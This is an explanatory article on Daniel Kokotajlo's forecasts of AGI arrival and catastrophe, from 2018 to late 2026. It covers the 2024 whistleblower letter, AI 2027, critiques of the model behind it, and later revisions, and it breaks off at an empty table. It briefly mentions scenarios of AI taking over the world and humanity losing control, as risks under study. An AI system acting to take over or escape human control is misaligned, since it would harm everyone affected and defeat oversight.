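# Daniel Kokotajlo's June 2024 forecasts of AGI and catastrophe, and how he revised them

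## What the June 2024 article reported and how it was received

Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts the progress of artificial intelligence and worked from 2022 to 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 4 June 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose reported two of his estimates in The New York Times: a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Kokotajlo has since moved his date for AGI, later during 2025 and then earlier again during 2026. People were still quoting the 70% estimate in mid-2026.

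Roose's article was mainly about a group of whistleblowers, and only a few sentences cover the two estimates. The NZ Herald also carried the article.

### The forecaster and the open letter

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. In a podcast interview later in 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he described about two years of forecasting, scenario planning and policy strategy, with some technical safety research on the side. Forecasting was therefore part of his job, but the 50% was a personal estimate. Roose presented both figures as Kokotajlo's beliefs and attributed neither to OpenAI.

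Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". OpenAI's standard exit papers included a promise not to criticise the company, and staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and told Roose that his equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI changed its policy and he kept the equity. The episode is decent evidence that he was sincere, but has no bearing on whether his probabilities were accurate.

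The news on 4 June was an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Kokotajlo had helped to organise. Thirteen people signed it, six of them anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff. The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and support open criticism. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

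The letter gives no date for AGI and no probability of catastrophe, so signing it did not mean endorsing a 70% chance of disaster. The signatories listed loss of control of AI systems “potentially resulting in human extinction” as a risk, along with inequality and misinformation, and wrote that they were hopeful all of these could be mitigated. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about at any current or former employer, in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8*.

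Kokotajlo also published his own statement that day, which also contained no numbers. He wrote, “Reasonable minds can disagree about whether AGI will happen soon”, and added that it seemed foolish to put so few resources into preparing.

### What a 50% chance by 2027 means

Roose wrote that Kokotajlo “believes there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2027”. The article does not put the forecast in quotation marks. It is Roose's paraphrase, and so is the 70%. The paraphrasing matters here because small differences in wording change what a probability refers to.

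Roose described AGI as a program “capable of doing anything a human can”, while Kokotajlo's own statement used the phrase “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”. Around the same time, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told the Financial Times that the company's mission was to build AI capable of the cognitive tasks a human could do today, a remark Mowshowitz also noted. Makanju's version leaves out physical work, which Roose's does not obviously exclude, and Kokotajlo's phrase requires more than human-level intelligence. A forecaster might well give a different date for each, and it is unclear from the article which one Kokotajlo had in mind.

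“By 2027” is also ambiguous. It could mean before 2027 begins or before it ends, a difference of a year in a forecast that reached only about three years ahead. Roose added “in just three years”, which suggests some time in 2027, so the end of that year is probably the fairer reading.

On that reading, the end of 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an event has happened. Readers can easily mistake a median for a prediction that the event will happen on that date. The forecast below has the same median, but its numbers are invented for illustration and are not Kokotajlo's.

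| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 2% | 2% |
| 2025 | 8% | 10% |
| 2026 | 15% | 25% |
| 2027 | 25% | 50% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 20% | 70% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

Someone who holds this view thinks there is only a 25% chance that AGI arrives during 2027 and a 50% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of that year. You can't tell from the median alone how much longer they would then expect to wait. Another forecaster could agree with every row down to 2027, and so have the same median, but put the whole remaining 50% after 2040.

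No outcome can refute a single 50% forecast, but the outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a sceptic had said in June 2024 that the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was 5%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the evidence favours the sceptic by a bit less than two to one, because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 95% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If AGI arrives by then, the evidence favours Kokotajlo by ten to one.

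### What the 70% covers

The second figure was the probability that advanced AI “will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity”. Roose noted that people in AI circles call this p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Everyone's p(doom) is a personal judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use the term to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Comparing two people's p(doom)s is therefore risky unless both have defined the bad outcome.

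As Roose worded it, Kokotajlo's 70% covers either extinction or a lesser catastrophe. Someone could reach that total by giving extinction a 60% chance and a lesser catastrophe 10%, or the reverse. Readers can't tell from the article how Kokotajlo divided the 70%, or how bad an event had to be for him to count it as catastrophic.

Roose also gave no date for the 70% chance of catastrophe. It can be multiplied by the 50% chance of AGI by 2027, giving a 35% chance of both, only if the 70% is conditional on AGI arriving by then, and Roose stated no such condition. If a catastrophe of this kind requires AGI first, at most 50 of the 70 percentage points can come from futures in which AGI arrives by 2027, and at least 20 must come from futures in which it arrives later. The 70% was therefore not a forecast about the next three years, and AGI arriving in the 2030s would not contradict it.

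The article gives few reasons for Kokotajlo's forecasts. Roose wrote that Kokotajlo had once thought AGI might arrive in 2050 and had shortened his timeline after seeing how quickly AI was improving. It gives no argument for the 70% figure, though the surrounding paragraphs are about Kokotajlo's loss of trust in OpenAI's safety procedures.

### Replies and criticism

OpenAI did not contest either number. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told Roose that the company was proud of its record of providing “the most capable and safest AI systems” and agreed that “rigorous debate is crucial”. Held also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees. Microsoft disputed a separate claim, which had little bearing on the estimate of catastrophe. Kokotajlo had said that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without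 approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesperson said the tests had not used any OpenAI models.

Roose included one general note of scepticism. He wrote that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a utilitarian-inspired movement that has become concerned with existential threats from AI, and that critics, whom he did not name, had accused the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. It is useful to know where such beliefs are common, but that doesn't settle whether 70% is too high.

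Casey Newton, who co-hosts the New York Times podcast Hard Fork with Roose, was more pointed in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day. Newton found the allegations thin and counted the Bing story as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint. He expected the letter to work as a Rorschach test: people who already feared AI would feel vindicated, and people who didn't would see “AI doomers” warning of disaster again without compelling evidence. He allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That defence works better for claims about what happened inside OpenAI than for the two probabilities, since someone can lay out much of the reasoning behind a forecast without revealing secrets.

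Three days later, Kokotajlo appeared in the second half of the Hard Fork podcast episode *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024). The hosts billed the segment as one of his first public interviews, about why he had risked almost $2 million in equity to warn of a reckless culture at OpenAI.

Most of the other commentary was about the letter, not the forecasts. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that the letter's signatories had focused on legal agreements when they should have described the dangers. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth demand. He thought it would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement, which would destroy the trust that got them into sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied that her colleagues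 asked about her ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay one. Mowshowitz, who collected these exchanges, backed the first three demands but thought the fourth went too far.

Achiam wrote that AI safety staff had always been free to worry in public: “We have been talking about p(doom) nonstop.” Mowshowitz doubted that they were quite that free. But if Achiam was even roughly right, stating a p(doom) was ordinary in Kokotajlo's profession, and his 70% was not a leak from inside the company. It was news because the number was so high and because of who gave it.

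Among the supporters, NYU Stern's human rights centre urged readers to press Congress for more systematic regulation in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble*, a commentary in TheWrap, argued that safety staff had left OpenAI because of its processes, not because they had seen a secret, unsafe breakthrough. If so, nobody should treat the 50% as a hint about an unreleased system.

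The most direct response to Kokotajlo's forecasting came some months later from Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of a vetoed California AI safety bill, who joined him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball disagreed with Kokotajlo about a good deal and thought some AI risks were overblown, mostly because institutions take longer to adopt a technology than people expect. But he had gone back to a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the coming years one by one, and found the part on 2024 so accurate that he could not easily discount Kokotajlo's catastrophe scenarios.

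That is a fair argument for listening to him, and it supports the 50% better than the 70%. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo named what he had got right in the essay, chiefly the rise of chatbots and the steady gains from building larger models. His biggest miss was on propaganda and censorship, where he had assumed that once AI made something technically possible, somebody would promptly do it. He had predicted AI's capabilities well but overestimated one of the main social harms, and a p(doom) depends on judging both.

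### How the wording changed in later reports

Some outlets stayed close to Roose's account. Thomas Barrabi's *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, published in the New York Post on 5 June, gave both figures and, like Roose, described the 50% as a chance. It changed only “catastrophically harm” to “severely harm”.

Futurism, a technology news site, built a story around the 70% estimate. Its headline, which the aggregator Best of AI listed under 10 June, was accurate: *OpenAI Insider Estimates 70 Percent Chance That AI Will Destroy or Catastrophically Harm Humanity*. The article's text was less precise, giving 70% as the chance that AI will "wreck" humanity and describing Kokotajlo as "convinced" that the industry would achieve AGI by 2027. "Convinced" was a serious distortion, because he had given even odds. A reader of this version would expect Kokotajlo to be plainly wrong if 2027 passed without AGI.

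Windows Central then drew on Futurism's report for its own article, *Will AI end humanity?*. In it, Kevin Okemwa wrote that Kokotajlo saw a 70% chance that AI “will end humanity”, and defined p(doom) as the probability of that outcome, leaving out the lesser catastrophes. The subheading above the passage referred to “inevitable doom”, although even on the harshest reading, 70% leaves a 30% chance of escape. Okemwa also set the figure beside 99.9% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 20% from Elon Musk, as if all three had answered the same question.

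Roose attributed the estimate to Kokotajlo alone, but a summary in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, attributes it to current and former OpenAI staff as a group. The AI-generated summary, in the entry *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight*, states that they “estimate up to a 70% chance of catastrophic or extinction-level harm”.

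## His dated estimates of when AGI would arrive, 2018 to February 2025

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020. In late 2022 he moved it to 2027, the estimate that Roose reported in June 2024. He kept it there until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028.

Most of these estimates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. His colleague Eli Lifland went through Kokotajlo's old statements and listed a median for each date. Kokotajlo had followed AI since about 2013, but Lifland found no numerical estimates from before 2018.

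| Date of estimate | Median | Milestone | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Human-machine intelligence parity | Inferred from his answer on Metaculus, a forecasting site: 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | Inferred from his updated answer: 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | AI "point of no return" | His statement at the time |
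| August 2021 | 2029 | Not specified | His recollection in December 2022 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | Not specified | His later recollection of joining OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Not specified | His comment that his timelines had shortened, plus his statement in February 2025 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | His answer in a written debate |
| February 2024 | 2027 | AGI | His remark that a 50% chance was about three years away |
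| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI | His statement at the time |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | His statement at the time |

The first two medians are rough. A 30% chance by 2040 doesn't determine the year when the probability reaches 50%, and Lifland wrote only that it "maybe means something like" 2070. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought in 2018 that AGI, if it had not already arrived, was equally likely to arrive in any given year. Then 30% by 2040 would imply a median of about 2061. The same calculation for early 2020 gives about 2047. So the 2018 figure could easily be off by a decade, though both medians were clearly much later than 2030.

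The difference in milestones is a bigger problem. The "point of no return" is roughly when it becomes too late for people to do much about the risk from AI, which could happen before AGI arrives. Some of the apparent drop from 2050 to 2030 may therefore reflect the change in milestone. I doubt this explains most of it, because nine months later his median for "AI timelines" in general was 2029.

The estimates also leave the time of year uncertain. Lifland plotted a bare "2027" as mid-2027, while Kokotajlo's remark in February 2024, taken literally, points to early 2027. The 50% estimate in Roose's article may have been for a date some months before the end of that year.

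### Why the date moved

Lifland gives no reason for the first move, from about 2070 to about 2050. Kokotajlo gave some background to the drop to 2030 in *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate with two other forecasters. He recalled that he began to research the question and form his own view in 2020. He considered about half a dozen methods, including surveys of AI scientists and extrapolation of world economic growth, and came to prefer a model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, and when developers would have that much.

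Kokotajlo has since recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the parameters to values he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. His date was much earlier than Cotra's because he used different inputs.

He explained the move from 2029 to 2027 only briefly, in a December 2022 comment under his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote that his timelines had "shortened somewhat" and that most of the change came from public information, not from what he had seen at OpenAI. He didn't specify the information or mention 2027 in the comment, but in February 2025 he confirmed that his median had been 2027 since 2022.

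By January 2025 he had seen evidence for both earlier and later dates, and on balance he kept his estimate of 2027. In the comments under *AI Timelines*, he wrote that AI had improved faster than he expected in 2024 on the benchmarks he cared about most, which test whether it can carry out long tasks by itself. But big new models were arriving more slowly than he expected. GPT-5 had not appeared, and companies seemed to be getting less out of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, apparently because they were running short of data. He had not expected that problem until around the level of a GPT-6.

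A month later he moved his estimate to 2028. The AI Futures Project quotes him as saying that the main reason was an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, known as "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for everything in real research work that the benchmark leaves out. Kokotajlo added that he probably found the argument convincing because events like the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions. This suggests that the argument and the slowdown shouldn't count as two independent reasons for the later date.

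### Comparison with the article's account

The 2050 forecast that Roose mentioned, from Kokotajlo's previous job, matches Lifland's list. What Kokotajlo saw inside OpenAI mostly doesn't explain why he changed his mind, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that it does.

His median had already moved from 2050 to 2029 by August 2021, before OpenAI hired him, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. At most two years of the shift to 2027 therefore happened during his time at OpenAI, and he attributes most of that change to public information too.

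It isn't clear when he joined. Lifland's list quotes Kokotajlo as saying early 2022, but the entry for December 2022 gives late 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the hiring a year after the August 2021 essay. All three dates fall after his estimate had reached 2029. If the latest date is right, he may also have taken some of the last two years off his estimate before he started.

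### The November 2023 debate

*AI Timelines*, written seven months before Roose's article, gives the fullest account of why Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

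The question was when AI would be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers used it for them. For Kokotajlo this was close to asking about AGI because, as he wrote in the comments, he expected AI to become able to do 99% of all tasks, including physical ones, in the same year that it could do the remote ones.

Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed that developers would build agents out of language models and that more computing power would make those agents better. His estimate of the computing power required was a few factors of ten lower than hers. One reason was that he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain. The other was that he thought short tasks could make up nearly all of the training, with a small amount of long-task training on top, whereas Cotra had thought AI might need a great deal of practice on long tasks.

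Cotra doubted a four-year timeline mainly because models were still poor at picking up unfamiliar skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs. She had also been surprised for several years at how few good products anyone had built with them. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies could use rough, unreliable systems internally long before the public could. He was then on an OpenAI team working to make models more capable, and he guessed that the team could work about ten times faster with an AI that did a remote engineer's work at ten times human speed. Cotra thought a tenfold speedup would take more than that.

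She gave about a 25% chance to AI being able to do the remote jobs within three or four years, while Kokotajlo gave 50%. She pointed out that a gap of that size is hard to argue about. Moving from 25% to 50% only takes evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their medians of 4 and 13 years make the disagreement look larger.

Erdil disagreed more fundamentally, giving even odds that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. He expected the AIs of the early 2030s to be valuable but to have bizarre weaknesses, such as losing track of long chains of reasoning. Kokotajlo asked why fixing such faults should take 30 more years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median essentially reflected the betting odds he would accept on intuition.

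Kokotajlo's date also rested partly on intuition. He said he could "quite easily" see AGI arriving in 2025, but that things take longer than he expects, so he doubled the wait from two years to four, which gives 2027. He defended doubling only the short scenarios by arguing that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps but not when they extend a measured trend. That seems reasonable to me, but it means the 50% came partly from a rule of thumb applied to an imagined scenario and partly from a model.

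He conceded in the debate that he had wrongly assumed that at least one company would pursue the fastest route to AGI "with gusto". At the time of the debate, he was assuming that governments and companies would not deliberately slow AI down by more than a year.

By early 2025, the evidence had gone against Erdil more than against the other two. In the comments, one reviewer judged that AI was progressing substantially faster than in Erdil's scenario. Cotra had shortened her timelines a lot because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. But she had again overestimated everyday use, as she still didn't have the flight-booking agent she had expected to have by then.

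### *What 2026 looks like*

The main reason to take Kokotajlo seriously as a forecaster is *What 2026 looks like*, the essay that had impressed Dean Ball. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He tried to write the most plausible single story he could, and expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

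He went back over the essay with the editor Clara Collier in 2026. The table draws on their conversation, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and on Alexander's review.

| Forecast made in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023: AI hype is "insane", and revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
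| 2024: the US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| 2024: nobody trains substantially bigger models, and the chip shortage eases | Wrong. Companies trained some bigger models, and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 to 2026: AI propaganda spreads and the internet splits into political territories | Mostly wrong, though Kokotajlo is unsure how much covert propaganda there is |
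| 2025: developers gain more from letting models work longer before answering than from making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Happened in late 2022, against people who didn't know they were facing an AI |
| 2026: AI assistants finally become useful for serious work | Right, in both Kokotajlo's and Collier's view |

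The forecast about models working longer impresses me most. In 2021 Kokotajlo described models that write notes to themselves while they work, and "bureaucracies" in which several models divide up a task and check each other's work. Developers now call these chain of thought and agent frameworks. He told Collier that he had simply kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

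He expected developers to turn language models into agents by training them on games, especially Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He also imagined assistants that would play video games with their users. He later realised that he hadn't weighed the cost of this feature against its revenue. Processing the images is expensive, and the feature would bring in little revenue.

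Collier suggested that people who expect AGI soon tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo accepted this for chip factories, most of which ran late, but not as a general pattern. He had forecast hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users for 2026, and told her the real number was already in the billions. So some of his forecasts were too fast and others too slow, and adding a few years to all of them would not correct them.

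I think this record should count for quite a lot, but less than its reputation suggests. Kokotajlo was grading himself in the interview, and Alexander, who wrote that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, co-wrote AI 2027 with him. The essay contains few probabilities, so nobody can check whether things he thought 50% likely happened half the time. People still read it because it turned out well, while similar essays that turned out badly have presumably been forgotten. Kokotajlo anticipated some of these objections in 2021 by challenging critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from that year.

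Cotra disagreed with Kokotajlo about the date, but in *AI Timelines* she counted him among a fairly small group whose recorded views in 2020 had been more correct than hers about how developers would build transformative AI and how fast AI would progress. She also worried that he tended to see how something could be done and conclude that it was only a few years away.

The essay stops just before 2027, the year that matters most for the 50%. Kokotajlo revealed in his December 2022 comment that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for that year. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had dropped the draft because it was too confusing and left too many questions open, and that he regretted not finishing it. The published essay successfully forecast the path from text predictors to chatbots to agents. When Collier asked how much that success should increase her trust in AI 2027,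 he said "not zero, but not infinite either", since the later scenario requires more technological leaps.

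## Models, measured progress and revised dates since AI 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025, when he and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027. By January 2026 he had moved it to December 2030, and by August 2026 to November 2028. He moved it later in large part because his team repaired its forecasting model, and then earlier mostly because AI coding had progressed quickly.

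During this period he also began to date narrower milestones, which news reports often confuse with AGI:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Full automation of AI research:** AIs carry out the whole process of developing better AIs, including the choice of experiments.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the team now means by AGI.
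- **Superintelligence:** an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Why the scenario is set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an imagined company, OpenBrain, automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence about a year later. Many readers took the title as the authors' expected date. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their mode, the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

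The two can differ because AGI could arrive decades late but only a few years early. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total is only 37% by the end of that year and doesn't pass 50% until late 2028. (These numbers are invented, not Kokotajlo's.)

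The title also reflects when the team began writing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started in early 2024. That median had become later by publication, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten suggested at the launch that people read the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

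### titotal's critique of the original model

AI 2027 was published with a model that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stricter milestone than AC. One version extended a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

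In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that this curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, however short the horizon is at the start. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

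titotal also objected that many other curves fit the same data, and that the model did badly when run backwards and compared with past progress.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied late in 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They rejected most of the criticisms but admitted some outright errors, blamed the model's poor fit to the past largely on a bug, and paid titotal $500. With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

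They stood by the superexponential curve and thought they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. They also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes general skill at long projects, which an AI would largely have by then.

The argument about infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply, and the forecast date depends on both. Lifland and Kokotajlo were right that a flawed model can be better than intuition alone. But if bug fixes and other corrections can move the median by more than two years, the original model was weak support for any particular year.

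### Later dates, August 2025 to January 2026

In August 2025, after talking to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kokotajlo put his median date for AGI at the end of 2029. In November he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and moved his median to around 2030. The AI Futures Project lists his January 2026 median as December 2030.

By then the team had built a new model, introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the superexponential version of the old model. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before a superhuman coder arrived, partly because the old model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the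 need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

The team wrote that these modelling changes had shifted its views more than new evidence had. The later dates therefore do not mainly reflect a slowdown in AI.

Kokotajlo mostly went with the new model even though it clashed with his intuition; he still felt that "we just aren't more than 5 years away" from AC. He took seriously current AI's inability to keep learning on the job and its need for huge amounts of data, but wasn't sure that AI had to overcome either limitation to automate most AI research. He also widened his range of dates, giving a 6% chance that AGI would not exist even in 2050. Some private information suggested earlier dates, and he expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months.

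### The January 2026 reports and "2034"

Newspapers reported on the new model in January 2026. A typical article, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opens by describing an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

The AI Futures Project published a correction that named The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some of these outlets had implied that AI 2027's authors were once confident about 2027. Most had compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with a date from the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Four had also attributed the default date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years.

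The year 2034 probably came from that default display. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie both gave it as a possible date for superintelligence. Nine months later, Voss (2026) applied the date to AGI instead, writing in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong. Lifland's AGI median in January 2026 was January 2035, which may have added to the confusion.

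In his notes on the new model, Kokotajlo gave 2034 as the date for AC if time horizons grew along a plain exponential and his other inputs stayed the same. He preferred the superexponential version.

### Real progress compared with AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the pace of progress on each measure with the dated numerical predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, so the team preferred to average by category.

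| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed, a gap the team attributed mainly to having overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, coding would be fully automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

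In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the team put it at 70% to 90%. By then the biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they were using. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario's section on mid-2026.

This is a useful check, though the authors chose the measures and graded themselves. It also covers only the gradual part of the scenario. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace through mid-2026 is weak evidence about whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence within a year or two.

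### Earlier dates in 2026

The table keeps the milestones apart. Each entry is Kokotajlo's median, except the last, which is for a chance slightly above 50%.

| Date of estimate | Automated Coder | Full automation of AI research | AGI (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | | 2028 |
| August 2025 | | | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | | | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | | December 2030 |
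| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | December 2028 | November 2028 |
| September 2026 | | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | | During 2027 | |

The first big revision came in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time, the second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months (1.6 doublings of 4 months each). So the revision came partly from new measurements and partly from his judgement of one model.

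By August his AC median was November 2027, and he gave an 80% chance that AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guessed that the main difference was "vibes-level", in that Kokotajlo intuitively expected progress in coding agents to lead to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expected it to take longer.

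Kokotajlo's TED-AI median is the closest match to the 2024 claim about AGI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post, who had looked it up on the team's forecast page, gave it as November 2028. The commenter also said that Kokotajlo's mode had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. That is less than half the 50% that Roose had reported, though TED-AI is a stricter milestone. The commenter asked why the median for full automation of AI research was a month later than the TED-AI median, when that automation ought to come first.

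Since August the team's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. Before that, the supplementary materials implied that the authors had allowed for such slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. Anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown would therefore expect later dates than these forecasts give.

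### The uplift calculation

The August update added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo had wanted this method since December. The team preferred it to extrapolating time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need, and the uplift an AC would provide is easier to estimate.

In the simple version, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x in August 2026 and guessed that AC would arrive when uplift reached 20x. He assumed that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

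The inputs are very uncertain. METR found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which it thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4x on average, and they may well have overestimated it. The same company's surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

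| Change | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
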